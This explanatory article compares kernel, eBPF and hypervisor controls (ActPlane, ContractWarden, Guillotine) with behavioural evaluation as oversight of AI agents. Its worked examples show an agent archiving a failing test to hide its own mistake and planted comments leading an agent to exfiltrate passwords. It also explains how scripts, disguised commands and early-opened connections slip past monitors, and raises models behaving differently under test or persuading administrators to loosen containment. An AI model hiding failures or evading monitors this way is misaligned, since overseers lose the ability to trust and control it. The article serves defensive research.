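# Kernel and hardware controls compared with behavioural evaluation as oversight of AI agents

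## What kernel and hardware controls check, and what behavioural evaluation checks

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools such as a shell, a browser or an email account, usually over many steps. The people who run agents can oversee them in two broad ways. They can use the operating system, the network or the processor to limit what the agent's programs are able to do, so that the limit holds whatever text the model produces. They can also study how the model behaves, by testing it before release and monitoring it in use. The first approach comes from computer security, where its main ideas date from the early 1970s, and the second comes mostly from machine learning. Many deployments use both, and how far to rely on each is an open question.

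### From a tool call to the hardware

Suppose a developer tells an agent to tidy a code repository and email the team a short report. The model itself produces text, perhaps some reasoning and then a tool call, which is a structured request naming a tool and its arguments. At this level, nearly everything that bears on meaning is present in some form, including the developer's instruction, the content of the files the model has read, and often a chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it acts. The chain of thought may not accurately describe what produced the action.

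The harness is the ordinary software around the model. It takes the tool call, runs it on the computer and returns the result. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the layer that maintains the agent's loop and mediates its access to shell, files and network. A check in the harness can use the tool's name and arguments, and sometimes the conversation, but it has very little information about what the tool then does. If the tool call is "run cleanup.sh", the harness has only the file name and, later, whatever the script printed.

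The running script is a process, and it needs the kernel, the core of the operating system, for almost anything that affects the world outside its own memory. It makes system calls, each of which requests a single operation. The Linux manual page *syscalls(2)* lists them: openat opens a file, rename moves one, execve starts another program, and connect reaches another machine. The kernel receives the call's number and arguments from an identifiable process, but not the developer's instruction or the conversation.

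Some kernel checks use even less information. Linux's seccomp filter lets a program give up system calls it does not need. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*, the filter receives the call's number and the values in its argument registers, but it cannot follow a pointer into the program's memory. Because a file's path is passed as a pointer, seccomp can block openat altogether but not for one particular file. The restriction is deliberate, because a program could otherwise change the path after the filter checks it and before the kernel uses it. Other kernel mechanisms, such as AppArmor and Landlock, enforce rules about particular files, and the documentation states that system-call filtering "isn't a sandbox".

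A hypervisor may sit beneath the kernel, running virtual machines and isolating each from the host and from the others. It handles memory pages, disk blocks and network packets. The guest operating system builds files and processes from this data, so a monitor outside the virtual machine has to reconstruct them. *Trust Boundary Semantic Gaps* (2026) describes this difficulty as the classic semantic-gap problem. At the lowest level, the processor executes instructions and enforces memory permissions. Some processors can also sign a statement of which code they have loaded (remote attestation), which identifies the software but does not show how it behaves.

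Lower layers of the system provide less information about what an agent's actions mean, but they cover more of those actions. An ordinary process reaches the disk and the network through the kernel, whatever tool, script or program the agent uses. Only some of those routes pass through the harness.

### The reference monitor

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out the requirements such a check must meet before anyone can rely on it. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and had to assume that some of them might write hostile programs. The study proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that program's user may do.

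Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism. It must be tamper-proof, since a program that can alter the check can turn it off. The system must always invoke it, because any program that runs without the check becomes part of the security mechanism and has to meet the same standard. It must also be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can establish that it works correctly in every case. Engineers now use the term "trusted computing base" for the parts of a system that must work correctly for its security claims to hold.

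The study applied these requirements to a commercial machine of the time, the HIS 635 with its GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined a user's program to its own area of memory, which is a simple kind of reference check. But the program had to call the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check suspended. If GCOS III itself is counted as the monitor, it was much too large to verify, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions.

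Linux is many times larger than GCOS III, so an agent control in the Linux kernel has the same weakness, and ActPlane's threat model therefore excludes kernel compromise. A hypervisor can be much smaller than the systems it runs. Anderson listed this option, a small control program that gives each user a separate virtual machine, as one of two ways to build a secure system.

A check inside the harness tends to fail the requirement that the system always invoke it. Suppose the harness refuses any tool call containing "git commit" until the tests have passed, but the agent runs a script it wrote earlier whose last line commits the changes. The harness checks the request to run the script, but it does not mediate the child process that makes the commit. Zheng and colleagues use this case in *ActPlane*, and it requires no bad intent. By contrast, child processes inherit their parent's seccomp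 filter.

A check that runs in the agent's own process is not tamper-proof. Son (2026), in *Governed MCP*, points out that a safety library there has exactly the agent's privileges, so there is no boundary between them. Son instead puts a gateway in the kernel of an experimental operating system. This makes complete coverage possible, but someone still has to check every path to a resource. The accompanying audit examined 21 system calls and found that six still reach resources without passing through the gateway.

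### Behavioural evaluation

Behavioural evaluation means running a model on chosen tasks and scoring what it does, to predict what it will do in use. For the tidying agent, a tester might build two hundred practice repositories, hide a comment in half of them that tells the agent to copy passwords into its report, and run the agent several times in each. A short program that searches the outgoing mail, or a second model that reads the transcript, can then count the failures. Errico (2026), in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, cites AgentDojo as a benchmark for attacks on agents and defences against them, and notes that such benchmarks do not operate at the point where a deployed agent's actions take effect.

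Behavioural evaluation measures how often the model fails on tasks in the practice repositories. That rate predicts failures in real repositories only if the practice repositories resemble the real ones in the ways that matter, the scorer catches the failures people care about, and the model does not behave differently when something in its surroundings suggests a test. Any of these conditions can fail without changing the score.

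One advantage of evaluation over kernel controls is that the tester controls what influences the agent. Running the agent in the same repository with and without a hidden comment shows how the comment affects its behaviour. A kernel in use handles each run only once, under whatever influences happen to be present.

Anderson's study criticised testing as a way to establish security. So-called tiger teams had been breaking into standard commercial systems, and into others whose makers claimed to have added security controls, to show how weak they were. The study objected that the results depended heavily on who was in the team, and that a failed attack would leave the system's security unknown, although no team was known to have failed yet. This objection applies in part to AI agents. A tester can estimate how often an agent blunders on ordinary tasks from a sample, with a precision that depends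 on the number of runs. But if an attacker picks the circumstances, or the model's conduct varies with them, the tester can conclude much less from a clean score, because the tests may have missed the one case where the agent fails.

### Four jobs of oversight

Oversight of an agent involves four jobs. Prevention stops an act before it takes effect. Detection establishes that the act took place. Explanation traces the act to its cause, whether an instruction, a stored memory, a mistake or a goal of the model's own. Correction changes the system to make a repeat less likely.

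Whether a kernel control prevents an act or only records it can depend on configuration. If seccomp returns an error for a system call, the call never runs. If the administrator chooses the logging action, the kernel logs the call and then runs it. The difference matters a lot for agents because, as Errico observes, they can make hundreds of tool calls a minute and many of the effects are permanent. If an agent sends out a password, for example, reading the log afterwards can't undo it. A behavioural evaluation prevents an act only if people read the result and then withhold the model, retrain it or narrow its permissions.

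A kernel log can give the process, the time and the file, which is often enough to reconstruct what happened. Explaining why it happened requires the prompts, tool outputs and memory that were in the model's context. Errico's specification therefore calls for a tamper-evident record that binds each action to its context. Correction depends on this explanation, since a planted instruction needs a different fix from an error-prone model.

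### A blocked act and an allowed act

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, the University of California San Diego, NVIDIA and other institutions, makes the strongest case for enforcement below the model. The researchers treat the model as an untrusted component, the way an operating system treats a potentially hostile program, and aim to prevent prohibited actions "regardless of their cause". A rule that blocks the agent's access to the password file protects the passwords whether an outsider planted an instruction, the model misread the task or the model had a harmful aim from the start, and nobody has to find out which of these happened. The argument also holds if the model is replaced, because it doesn't depend on assumptions about the model.

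The same researchers argue that correcting a control by narrowing the set of permitted actions keeps everything previously excluded out, provided the enforcement mechanism is unchanged and working. Retraining offers no comparable assurance, because a model that has unlearned one fault may have picked up another, which only a new evaluation can detect. They also cite a long record of attackers evading defences that rely on the model's own robustness, but grant that such defences can substantially reduce the number of successful attacks.

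All of this holds only under the conditions that *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* states: the trusted computing base works, every relevant action goes through the check, and the policy is the right one. Enforcing a policy does not show that it captures what people wanted. Checking every relevant action is also difficult. In one incident, OpenAI's agents got past their isolation and compromised systems at Hugging Face. The paper attributes this to failures including incomplete mediation and excess privilege, rather than to any inherent weakness of containment.

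The reply begins with acts that the policy allows. Suppose the tidying agent runs twice in the same repository and makes the same calls each time. The table shows these calls in simplified form.

| System calls | Effect | Reason in run A | Reason in run B |
|---|---|---|---|
| getdents64 | Lists the folders | To find stale files | To find stale files |
| openat, read | Reads a settings file | To check whether old scripts still need it | A planted comment says to copy its passwords into the report |
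| rename | Moves a failing test to an archive folder | The agent takes the test to be obsolete | The failure would expose a fault in the agent's earlier work |
| rmdir | Removes an empty folder | The folder is empty | The folder is empty |
| execve, connect, sendto | Starts the mail program and sends the report | To tell the team what changed | To send out the passwords along with the changes |

A tidying agent needs permission to take each of these steps. *AgenticOS* (2026), a proposal for an operating system built around declared tasks, observes that calls such as open, connect and execve are neutral in isolation and extremely powerful in combination. *AgentKernel*, a design paper by Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), adds that checks on system calls miss the cause of an action. When an agent writes a file using content from a poisoned memory, the checks register an ordinary write. Blocking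 an occasional write would also leave the memory in place for the next session. The operator cannot solve the problem by tightening the rules, because an agent that may not read files or send mail cannot do the job.

The table leaves out two kinds of difference between runs. The first is content, such as the passwords in run B's message. The kernel normally can't read them because the mail program encrypts the message first, but a check at the mail server could find them. Information-flow control, which labels sensitive data and tracks it wherever it goes, could also find them to some extent. But if it labels whole processes, it would also label run A, whose agent read the same settings file, and a strict rule would block that agent's harmless report. The archived test is harder because the same bytes move to the same place in both runs, so any monitor that checks only actions must give both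 the same verdict. The log entries also match, so the kernel's record doesn't help an investigator afterwards.

Each side accepts part of the other's approach. Zou and colleagues keep enforcement at the system call as a backstop for their checks on meaning, and the position paper accepts model-based reasoning so long as an independent mechanism authorises the action. The practical difficulty is connecting the meaning of an agent's actions to its system calls. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that captures an agent's exchanges with its model and the kernel events that follow, and links them by process ancestry, timing and matching arguments. In one staged attack, a hidden instruction led a coding agent to send a system file to an outside server. The tool reduced 521 events to 37, and a second language model judged the actions inconsistent with the agent's task.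 The tool slowed three ordinary coding tasks by an average of 2.9 per cent.

This was a single attack, which the researchers staged themselves, and the tool detected it but did not block it. The tool also relied on another language model for its verdict. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* objects to using a language model as the reference monitor because hostile input can mislead that model too, and because no formal specification defines which actions it should refuse after which earlier events. Without such a specification, nobody can prove that the model will refuse those actions.

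## Rules for coding agents enforced in the operating system kernel

Zheng and colleagues released ActPlane in June 2026. It uses a language model to write rules and fixed code in the Linux kernel to enforce them. It is mainly for coding agents, for which many software projects already write instructions. The researchers counted how many of those instructions a kernel could enforce, then measured how well ActPlane enforced them.

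### The rules that projects write for their agents

Many projects keep a file named CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md that tells coding agents how to work in the repository. Zheng and colleagues collected these files from 64 popular repositories on 23 May 2026 and used language models to split them into 2,116 statements and label each one. Human reviewers checked a sample of 100. About 64 per cent of the statements (1,361) required, forbade or set conditions on something the agent might do, and the rest described the project.

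The researchers sorted these 1,361 policies by what a checker would need in order to enforce them.

| What a checker needs | Share of policies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A single event, such as a command or a file access | 29% | Never push directly to the main branch |
| A record of several events | 16% | Run all the tests before committing |
| The content of a file | 38% | Prefer one way of declaring variables |
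| The model's reasoning or wording | 17% | Explain the reasoning before making a change |

ActPlane targets the policies about events, which make up 45 per cent of the total (607 policies). Rules about file content require linters and static analysers, programs that search source code for forbidden patterns. Rules about reasoning or wording require a person or another model to read what the agent writes. These shares describe the instructions of popular, mostly recent AI projects. Many of those instructions concern work habits, so the shares do not show what proportion of dangerous acts a kernel could stop.

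The kernel can enforce few of these policies as written. For example, it cannot enforce "Run all the tests before committing" until someone specifies which command runs the tests in that repository. Among the policies that concern events or file content, only 26 per cent gave every path and command. Another 64 per cent required knowledge of the repository, and 9 per cent depended on the current task. Among policies about several events, 95 per cent relied on such context. The researchers therefore let the agent write the rules, since it has usually read the repository already.

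### From a sentence to a kernel check

Suppose a project wants to keep the data in its .env file, a settings file that often contains passwords, from leaving the machine. In ActPlane's rule language, an agent could write this:

```
source SECRET = file "**/.env"
rule keep-env-local:
  block connect endpoint "*" if SECRET
  because "Data from .env must stay on this machine."
```

A compiler translates the rule into a compact table of patterns and labels, then passes the table to an enforcement engine already running in the kernel as a set of eBPF programs.

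eBPF allows an administrator to run small programs inside the Linux kernel without modifying the kernel's own code. Each program attaches to a hook, a fixed point such as the place where the kernel opens files, and runs whenever the kernel reaches that point. A faulty program there could damage the whole system, so a component called the verifier examines each one before it loads. Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, a paper on tracing the files and processes that an agent affects, list what the verifier must establish: the program has bounded control flow, uses only valid memory and calls kernel functions with the right types of data. These checks protect the kernel from the program. They do not establish that the program enforces the right rule.

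eBPF programs can also store information between events, which the .env rule requires. Seccomp judges each system call on its own. Landlock lets an ordinary program restrict its own access to files without administrator rights, but the program has to choose the restrictions in advance. Neither can express "no connections once this process has read .env". ActPlane does it with labels that follow the data:

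1. The agent starts a script. The engine copies the parent process's labels to the new process.
2. The script reads .env. The path matches the rule's source, so the engine adds the label SECRET to the process.
3. The script writes some notes to another file, and the engine adds SECRET to that file.
4. A different program reads the notes and acquires the label too.
5. That program asks to connect to an outside server. The hook runs before the kernel makes the connection, finds SECRET among the program's labels and refuses the request.

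Each label is one bit in a 64-bit number, so the engine can merge two sets of labels with a single operation. Propagation only adds labels.

A rule can "block" an operation before it happens, "kill" the offending process just after the operation, or "notify" the agent with a message while letting the operation proceed. When Zheng and colleagues had a model translate all 607 policies, 66 per cent of the resulting clauses only notified the agent, which reminds it reliably but does not stop the operation. Another 29 per cent blocked an operation and 5 per cent killed a process.

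The agent also has to understand why an action was refused. Linux normally returns an error code meaning "operation not permitted", which does not identify the rule or suggest what to do instead. ActPlane's engine reports the number of the matching rule to a program outside the kernel. That program looks up the text after "because" in that rule and writes it to a feedback file, which the harness passes to the model. An agent that tries to commit too early might read that it must run the tests first.

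### How well the rules worked

Zheng and colleagues compared ActPlane with other controls on 38 rules chosen from 15 repositories. They had an agent generate five short work sessions for each rule. Two sessions complied with the rule and three broke it: one directly through a tool call, one inside a script, and one behind a command that looked harmless. The baselines were a language model that approved or refused each tool call, pattern matching on tool calls, and FIDES, which tracks information flow between tools. The researchers also ran ActPlane without its explanations.

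A language model judged the outcomes. It counted a violation as resolved if the control caught it and the agent then turned towards compliance.

| Control | Correct outcomes | Violations resolved, of 114 | Compliant sessions disturbed, of 76 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model approving tool calls | 48.4% | 44 | 28 |
| Pattern matching | 45.3% | 38 | 28 |
| FIDES | 48.9% | 41 | 24 |
| ActPlane without explanations | 53.7% | 27 | 1 |
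| ActPlane | 75.8% | 86 | 18 |

All the controls did about equally well on direct violations. ActPlane's advantage came from scripts and disguised commands, which gave the tool-call checks little information. A repeat of the test with a second model produced the same ranking. Each test used the same model as agent and judge, but a manual review of the doubtful cases and 50 random ones found no errors.

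The score without explanations was low mainly because the agent complied less often after the kernel engine detected a violation. The engine still detected 75 per cent of violations, against 77 per cent for the full system. But the agent complied after only 31 per cent of those detections, compared with 98 per cent when it received an explanation.

Most of the remaining errors came from the model that translated the rules. Overly broad rules caused 17 of the 18 false alarms, and violations were missed when the rules were too narrow. The researchers gave the translator evidence from the 28 failed cases and let it revise each rule once, after which ActPlane resolved 26 of them. Because they retested it on the same cases, the result shows that the rules can be repaired, but not how they would then handle new violations.

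The safety test used 361 workplace and personal-assistant tasks from the OpenAgentSafety benchmark, including copying out credentials, wiping system settings and tampering with financial records. Before each task, a separate agent read the task description and wrote rules for it. Without ActPlane, the tested agent behaved unsafely in 106 tasks. With it, the kernel stopped 78 of these, or 74 per cent. ActPlane also intervened in 16 per cent of the tasks that the agent had completed safely without it.

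The 74 per cent result does not show whether a good tool-call check would have done as well on these tasks, because the test compared ActPlane only with no enforcement. The tasks also called for the unsafe act, so the rule writer could anticipate it from the task description. A rule writer would have no such warning of a hostile instruction on a web page that the agent opens halfway through a job.

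In the 28 tasks that ActPlane missed, the harm was a chat message, harmful text in a file, or a change inside a service such as a database. ActPlane is not designed to check messages or file content. For the changes inside services, the rule writer had written a suitable rule, but the agent made the change in a way that the hooks did not cover.

ActPlane slowed a replay of an agent's tool actions by 1.9 per cent with 32 rules loaded. Compiling the Linux kernel, which involves far more file operations, took 6.5 per cent longer with 32 rules and up to 8.4 per cent longer with 100. Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested a fixed version of ActPlane against their competing system, ContractWarden, and reported much higher overheads than these. On tests that did almost nothing except open and read files, ActPlane's overhead was 33 to 61 per cent in a virtual machine and 137 to 179 per cent on a physical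 one. ContractWarden's was about 12 to 13 per cent in the virtual machine and 36 to 62 per cent on the physical one.

With 100 rules, ActPlane raises the time to open a file from 0.58 to 13.4 microseconds. The delay is significant for a program that opens a million files, but it barely affects an agent, which spends most of its time waiting for the model, typically 2 to 10 seconds per reply.

### What a monitor of one run can enforce

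Better hooks and rules could close some of these gaps, but others would remain even with perfect engineering. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider proved that a mechanism can enforce only safety properties if it works by observing a program's steps one at a time and stopping the program when the next step would break a policy.

A policy is a safety property if, for every run that violates it, there is a number *i* such that every run with the same first *i* events also violates it. In other words, every violation becomes certain after a finite number of events. This matters because a monitor has only the events so far to go on. Stopping a program while some continuation would still satisfy the policy might cut off an acceptable run, so if a violation never becomes certain at any finite point, there is never a point at which the monitor can justifiably stop the program.

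"No network send after reading a secret" is a safety property, and Schneider used a very similar policy as his own example. A monitor can enforce it with two states:

```
   any event except            any event except
   reading a secret            a network send
       +-----+                     +-----+
       |     |                     |     |
       |     v                     |     v
---> [  CLEAN  ] -- reads a --> [ EXPOSED ] -- network --> BLOCK
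                    secret                      send
```

The monitor starts in the CLEAN state and allows everything, including network sends. When the program reads a secret, the monitor moves to EXPOSED and stays there. EXPOSED has no permitted transition for a network send, so the monitor blocks the send. ActPlane's SECRET label records the same two states for each process and file.

"Update the documentation when the program's behaviour changes" is not a safety property, because the agent could always update the documentation later. It becomes one if the rule includes a deadline. Under one rule that Zheng and colleagues describe, the agent should rerun a code generator after changing a certain kind of file. ActPlane checks this when the agent commits its work, and if the agent hasn't rerun the generator by then, it has definitely broken the rule.

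In *ClawLess*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) permanently remove an agent's permission to write to outside connections once it reads a sensitive file. They express this rule in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what holds at later times. They assume that the agent will eventually turn malicious and that anything it has read may appear in anything it sends. Under these assumptions, a policy that didn't track what the agent had read would have to forbid either all reading of sensitive files or all outside connections, even for agents that never do both. ClawLess uses an automated solver to check its policies, for example to ensure that a downloaded script never has more permissions than the agent running it, but the solver cannot detect sensitive files that someone forgot to list.

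The monitor also has to receive the right events. ActPlane checks a process when it opens a network connection, but not each time it sends data. If the process opened the connection before reading the secret, the monitor never receives the "network send" in the diagram. Cui and colleagues found this gap when they tested ActPlane on 19 security properties. It passed nine, partly met four, failed three, did not support two, and handled one differently. They drew the properties from ContractWarden's threat model and ran each test on ActPlane once, so the results are better evidence of particular gaps than of overall quality. ContractWarden, which also checks when a process sends data, passed all 570 runs of the same tests.

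### Why labels block some harmless acts

The rule about secrets stands in for the real goal, which is to keep outsiders from learning the secret. That goal concerns information flow, and no single run can show whether a program meets it.

Schneider concluded that a monitor that observes single runs of a program cannot exactly enforce a policy of keeping a secret. A program keeps a secret if changing the secret makes no difference to what outsiders observe, so checking the policy means comparing runs. For example, two programs might each read a password and send one digit over the network. The first always sends 1, and the second sends the last binary digit of the password. If that digit is 1, both programs read the same file and send the same message, but only the second leaks information. To tell them apart, an observer would have to change that digit, run each program again and compare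 the messages.

Labels approximate it by tracking whether the secret could have influenced a process, so they would stop both programs, including the harmless one. Designers accept such errors to avoid missing real leaks. For example, Agent-Warden marks a parent process when a marked child process ends, although Cui and colleagues state that no data may have passed between the two processes.

Too many labels are a particular problem for agents whose model runs on a remote server, because every step requires the network. If the harness acquires the label, a strict rule cuts the agent off from its own model. ActPlane's language allows exceptions for chosen addresses, while ContractWarden has no list of permitted destinations. An exception for the model's address restores the agent's access, but the secret can then reach the model's provider in the next prompt.

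Labels can also miss leaks. A program may act differently depending on a secret without copying any of it, and an outsider might infer the secret from the timing. Cui and colleagues exclude such implicit flows, and ActPlane's threat model excludes side channels.

### Two runs with the same events

Even when no secrets are involved, kernel rules can't distinguish between actions that differ only in motive. The tidying agent, for example, archives a failing test in run A because it takes the test to be obsolete, and in run B to hide a mistake. If the kernel receives exactly the same system calls, arguments and results in both runs, rules based on that information will treat both runs the same way.

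The monitor's decision rule assigns "allow" or "block" to any sequence of events. The sequences for runs A and B are identical, so the rule must return the same verdict at every step of both runs. If the policy permits run A and forbids run B, the monitor is wrong about one of them.

Adding randomness to the monitor does not help. If it blocks this sequence with probability *p*, it wrongly blocks run A with probability *p* and wrongly allows run B with probability 1 − *p*. The two error rates always add up to 1, as they would if the monitor ignored the events and tossed a coin. Labels and temporal rules do not help either, because the monitor computes them from the same events.

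The proof assumes that the events match completely. In practice, an agent with a bad purpose will often do something different, such as reading an extra file. Harmful sequences of individually acceptable steps, like those taken by a long-running model at OpenAI, also leave a different record from harmless work, so a monitor that stores the whole sequence can at least try to detect them.

When the events match, the monitor needs another source of information, such as the model traffic that AgentSight links to kernel events. AgentSight reads this traffic by attaching probes to the functions a program uses to send and receive encrypted data, where prompts and replies are still readable. If the model's reply in run B mentions the wish to hide a mistake, the monitor's inputs differ between the runs and the proof no longer applies.

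Besides the staged attack, Zheng and colleagues tried AgentSight on an agent that kept repeating a failed web search. System calls alone would have shown a lot of repeated activity. Given the model traffic as well, a second language model could identify the cause: the agent received an error, reasoned about it and repeated the same faulty request.

AgentSight's evaluation consists of three case studies. The tool links replies to events within a time window of 100 to 500 milliseconds, so it could connect some that merely happened together. If the model's text leaves out the real reason for an action, two runs may still contain the same events and text. The proof would then also apply to a monitor with this larger set of inputs.

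### Whether the kernel can judge context

Errico reaches a similar conclusion from the practical side in the AARM specification of February 2026, which distinguishes actions that are always forbidden from those whose acceptability depends on context. An agent may normally send email, for example, but should not send customer records to an outsider when the user asked for an internal sales summary. Deleting database records is normally forbidden, but may be right if the user asked the agent to clear out test data. When the context is unclear, the system should hold the action until it has more information.

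Errico considers kernel monitoring strong only against actions that are always forbidden, and treats it as a backstop for checks made elsewhere. Vendors cannot claim AARM compliance based on kernel monitoring alone.

These ratings are design judgements, and one seems too pessimistic. Errico rates the kernel as weak at catching an agent that reads sensitive files and then sends data out, but the labels in ActPlane and ContractWarden are designed to catch this. However, the labels cannot establish whether the user wanted the data to go to that recipient.

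Vendors such as Red Hat claim instead that only kernel enforcement gives auditors a firm guarantee. A good argument for this is that an auditor can read the rule, confirm that it was in force before the agent started and check that the agent has no permission to change it. None of this requires estimating how the model usually behaves. Checks inside the agent's own software have much more context, but Errico rates them as easier to bypass.

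Zheng and colleagues guarantee only that ActPlane checks "every event delivered to a configured hook". A rule that names the git program does not cover another program that does the same job, although the engine can still check the files and connections that program uses. An auditor therefore has to examine the list of hooks as well as the rules. These checks can show that certain acts were impossible by certain routes, which is also the aim of the file and network sandboxes in commercial products such as Anthropic's, but they cannot show that the agent did what the user wanted. The vendors' claim is convincing for fixed prohibitions, and Errico's for anything that depends on the purpose of the act.

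### A classifier in the kernel, and declared intent

One possible response is to give the kernel some ability to interpret meaning. Governed MCP, by Son, includes a language model with about 7 billion parameters in its kernel gateway. For each tool call, the system prompts the model to classify the action and compares the scores for "Safe" and "Dangerous" as the next word. It blocks the call if the model classifies the action as "Dangerous" with more than 90 per cent confidence, and blocks every call if the model is unavailable.

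Son tested the system on 101 tool calls. It caught 30 of the 37 dangerous ones and wrongly blocked 9 of the 64 harmless ones. With the language model switched off, the remaining rules caught only 10 dangerous calls. The difference is large, but Son wrote and labelled the tool calls himself. One of the misses was a command that hid every file in a website's folder, which the model misclassified as ordinary renaming. Each check takes about 358 milliseconds and the checks run one at a time, so the system can handle fewer than three calls per second.

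The classifier helps the kernel assess what an action does, but it does not solve the problem of identical runs. It receives the tool's name and arguments, so the same call made for two different reasons gets the same score. Adding the conversation would give the classifier more context, but would also expose it to an attacker's instructions. The classifier also tends to flag harmless input. In a separate test outside the gateway, the same base model flagged 86 per cent of the safe prompts in XSTest, a benchmark for exaggerated caution.

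*AgenticOS* proposes another response, which is to declare the agent's intent in advance and turn the declaration into permissions. The 361 safety tasks are close to a test of this idea, because the rule writer used only the task description. Zheng and colleagues report that for 58 of the tasks, the description named nothing a kernel could check, and the rule writer produced no rule. For the rest, a declaration can stop an agent from acting outside its task. For instance, an agent that has to tidy a repository does not need permission to create user accounts.

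But the same declaration covers run A and run B, since both began with the same request to tidy the repository. The monitor's inputs are still identical, so its verdict is too. The agent could write a new declaration before each step, and the two runs' declarations might then differ, but this would help only if the agent honestly declared that it was hiding a mistake.

### Who writes the rule

The value of kernel enforcement also depends on who writes the rules. In ActPlane, agents write most of them. A model translated all 607 policies in 34 minutes at 2.8 cents each, while Zheng and colleagues estimate that a software engineer would cost about 11 dollars per rule. Every rule compiled after at most one retry, but compilation shows only that a rule is well formed. In the comparison test, many well-formed rules were too broad or too narrow.

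To limit the damage from a bad or manipulated rule author, ActPlane treats rules differently depending on when they were loaded. Rules loaded before the agent starts bind it throughout. The agent can later add restrictions for itself and its sub-agents, but it cannot remove or weaken the ones it inherited. An agent controlled by an attacker may write useless rules for itself, but the earlier rules remain in force. Rules that the agent writes for itself therefore help when a cooperative agent makes mistakes, but offer no protection against a hostile one.

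This arrangement does not require a person to approve the binding rules. In the test on 361 tasks, another model wrote them and nobody corrected them by hand.

In ContractWarden, a person lists the files and folders that need protection, and a model proposes one of three settings for each: allow, deny, or "no egress", which lets the agent read the file but then cuts off its network access. The person must confirm or change every setting. ContractWarden starts the task as a paused process, installs the rules in the kernel, reads them back to check them, and only then lets the process run. If any step fails, the process never runs.

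ContractWarden's three settings per file are much easier to review than ActPlane's 607 translated policies, which total 1,283 lines. However, ContractWarden cannot express most working rules, such as running the tests before committing. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that a person may leave out an important file or choose too permissive a setting. They have not studied how long people take over these decisions or how quickly they tire of them. Errico cites research in which reviewers under heavy load began to approve requests automatically. Approving one contract per task should be less tiring than approving every action, but nobody has tested this for ContractWarden.

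The evidence favours dividing the rule-writing between people and agents. People can set a few firm limits on valuable files and network access, where a mistake could be permanent, while agents can write the many rules that depend on knowledge of the repository, where a mistake usually means a wasted step. One of ActPlane's own tests fits this division. On 21 coding tasks, an agent wrote the initial rules and adjusted them 110 times as it worked. According to Zheng and colleagues, scores for meeting the user's request and for implementation and testing each rose by almost 10 points, but compliance scores rose by only 2.8. Cui and colleagues suggest combining a container or Landlock, ContractWarden's human-approved limits, and software in the agent's own runtime that explains refusals, but they did not test the combination.

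## A proposed hypervisor for isolating malicious models

ActPlane offers no protection against a model that takes over the Linux kernel. *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) addresses that case. It assumes that a deployed model may be hostile, may study its surroundings for a way out, and may run any software on its own processors, including the operating system. It proposes a hypervisor, new processor hardware and physical switches meant to contain such a model.

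Guillotine is an unbuilt design. Mickens and colleagues presented it in 2025 at HotOS, an operating systems workshop, without a prototype or measurements. They call their discussion speculative because the artificial general intelligence they want to contain did not exist when they wrote. Philosophers and AI researchers had long debated whether people could keep a powerful model in an "AI box". As far as Mickens and colleagues know, their paper is the first to work out what the box would require of processors, memory and devices.

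### Separate cores and monitored ports

An ordinary hypervisor runs on the same processor cores as its guests. The processor stops a guest from reading the hypervisor's memory directly, but its caches and other internal parts hold traces of both programs' work. A guest can sometimes use these traces as a side channel, timing its own operations to infer what the hypervisor has been doing.

Guillotine removes most of the hardware shared by the model and the hypervisor. The model runs only on "model cores" and the hypervisor only on "hypervisor cores", and each group has its own memory and caches. Model cores have no electrical connection to the hypervisor's memory, so a wrong permission setting could not expose that memory to the model.

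A hypervisor core can halt a model core, read and change its registers and memory, run it one instruction at a time, clear its caches or cut its power. It can also lock the model's memory so that no new machine code can run there, which is meant to stop the model from rewriting itself. However, a model with access to an interpreter such as Python could still write and run new scripts, because the interpreter treats them as data.

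The model reaches everything else, including disks, networks and graphics processors (GPUs), through channels called ports. If the tidying agent's model wants to send its report, the exchange works like this:

1. The model writes the request into a small area of memory that both sides can use, and this interrupts a hypervisor core.
2. The hypervisor core reads the request and checks whether it is reasonable.
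3. If it is, the hypervisor core operates the network card itself.
4. The hypervisor core writes the reply into the shared area and interrupts the model core.

The hypervisor grants each port separately, for one device, so a model without a network port has no network access. The hypervisor also sets up the encrypted connections, so it has the text of each message before encryption. In the earlier example, the Linux kernel could not read the passwords in run B's email, but Guillotine's hypervisor could have, unless the model had disguised them.

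Each connection carries a certificate identifying the sender as a Guillotine system, so the recipient can tell that it may be dealing with a dangerous model. Guillotine hypervisors also refuse connections from one another so that their models cannot work together to improve themselves.

Mickens and colleagues want to keep the model from learning how its enclosure works, but hiding the enclosure itself would be much harder. *On the Impossibility of a Perfect Hypervisor* (2025) argues that no hypervisor can be both undetectable and free of overhead. A model that has to access every device through shared-memory requests also has an obvious clue that it is enclosed. This matters for behavioural evaluation because a model that recognises the enclosure may behave differently inside it.

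### The six isolation levels

Administrators supervise the system from a control console, a separate machine with its own connections to the hypervisor cores. The console can place the model at any of six levels.

| Level | What the model can do | State of the hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Standard | Use its ports under normal monitoring | Running |
| 2. Probation | Use its ports with restrictions, extra logging or both | Running |
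| 3. Severed | Compute, but use no ports | Running, so hypervisor cores can examine the model |
| 4. Offline | Nothing | All cores off, with network and power cables disconnected but undamaged |
| 5. Decapitation | Nothing | As offline, but with cables damaged so that someone must replace them |
| 6. Immolation | Nothing | Cores, cables and cooling destroyed by fire, flooding, an electromagnetic pulse or other means |

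The software hypervisor can move the model to a stricter isolation level by itself, but never to a looser one. At least three of the console's seven administrators must agree to tighten the isolation, and at least five to relax it. The console and the hypervisor cores exchange regular signals, and if either side stops receiving them, the system goes offline.

Under the voting rule, a model that wins over four administrators can neither relax the isolation nor stop the remaining three from tightening it, but a model that wins over five can do both. Any three administrators can also take the strictest step, so three who are mistaken or deceived could destroy a data centre. Voting protects against persuasion only if the administrators judge independently, and a message that convinces one may well convince the others.

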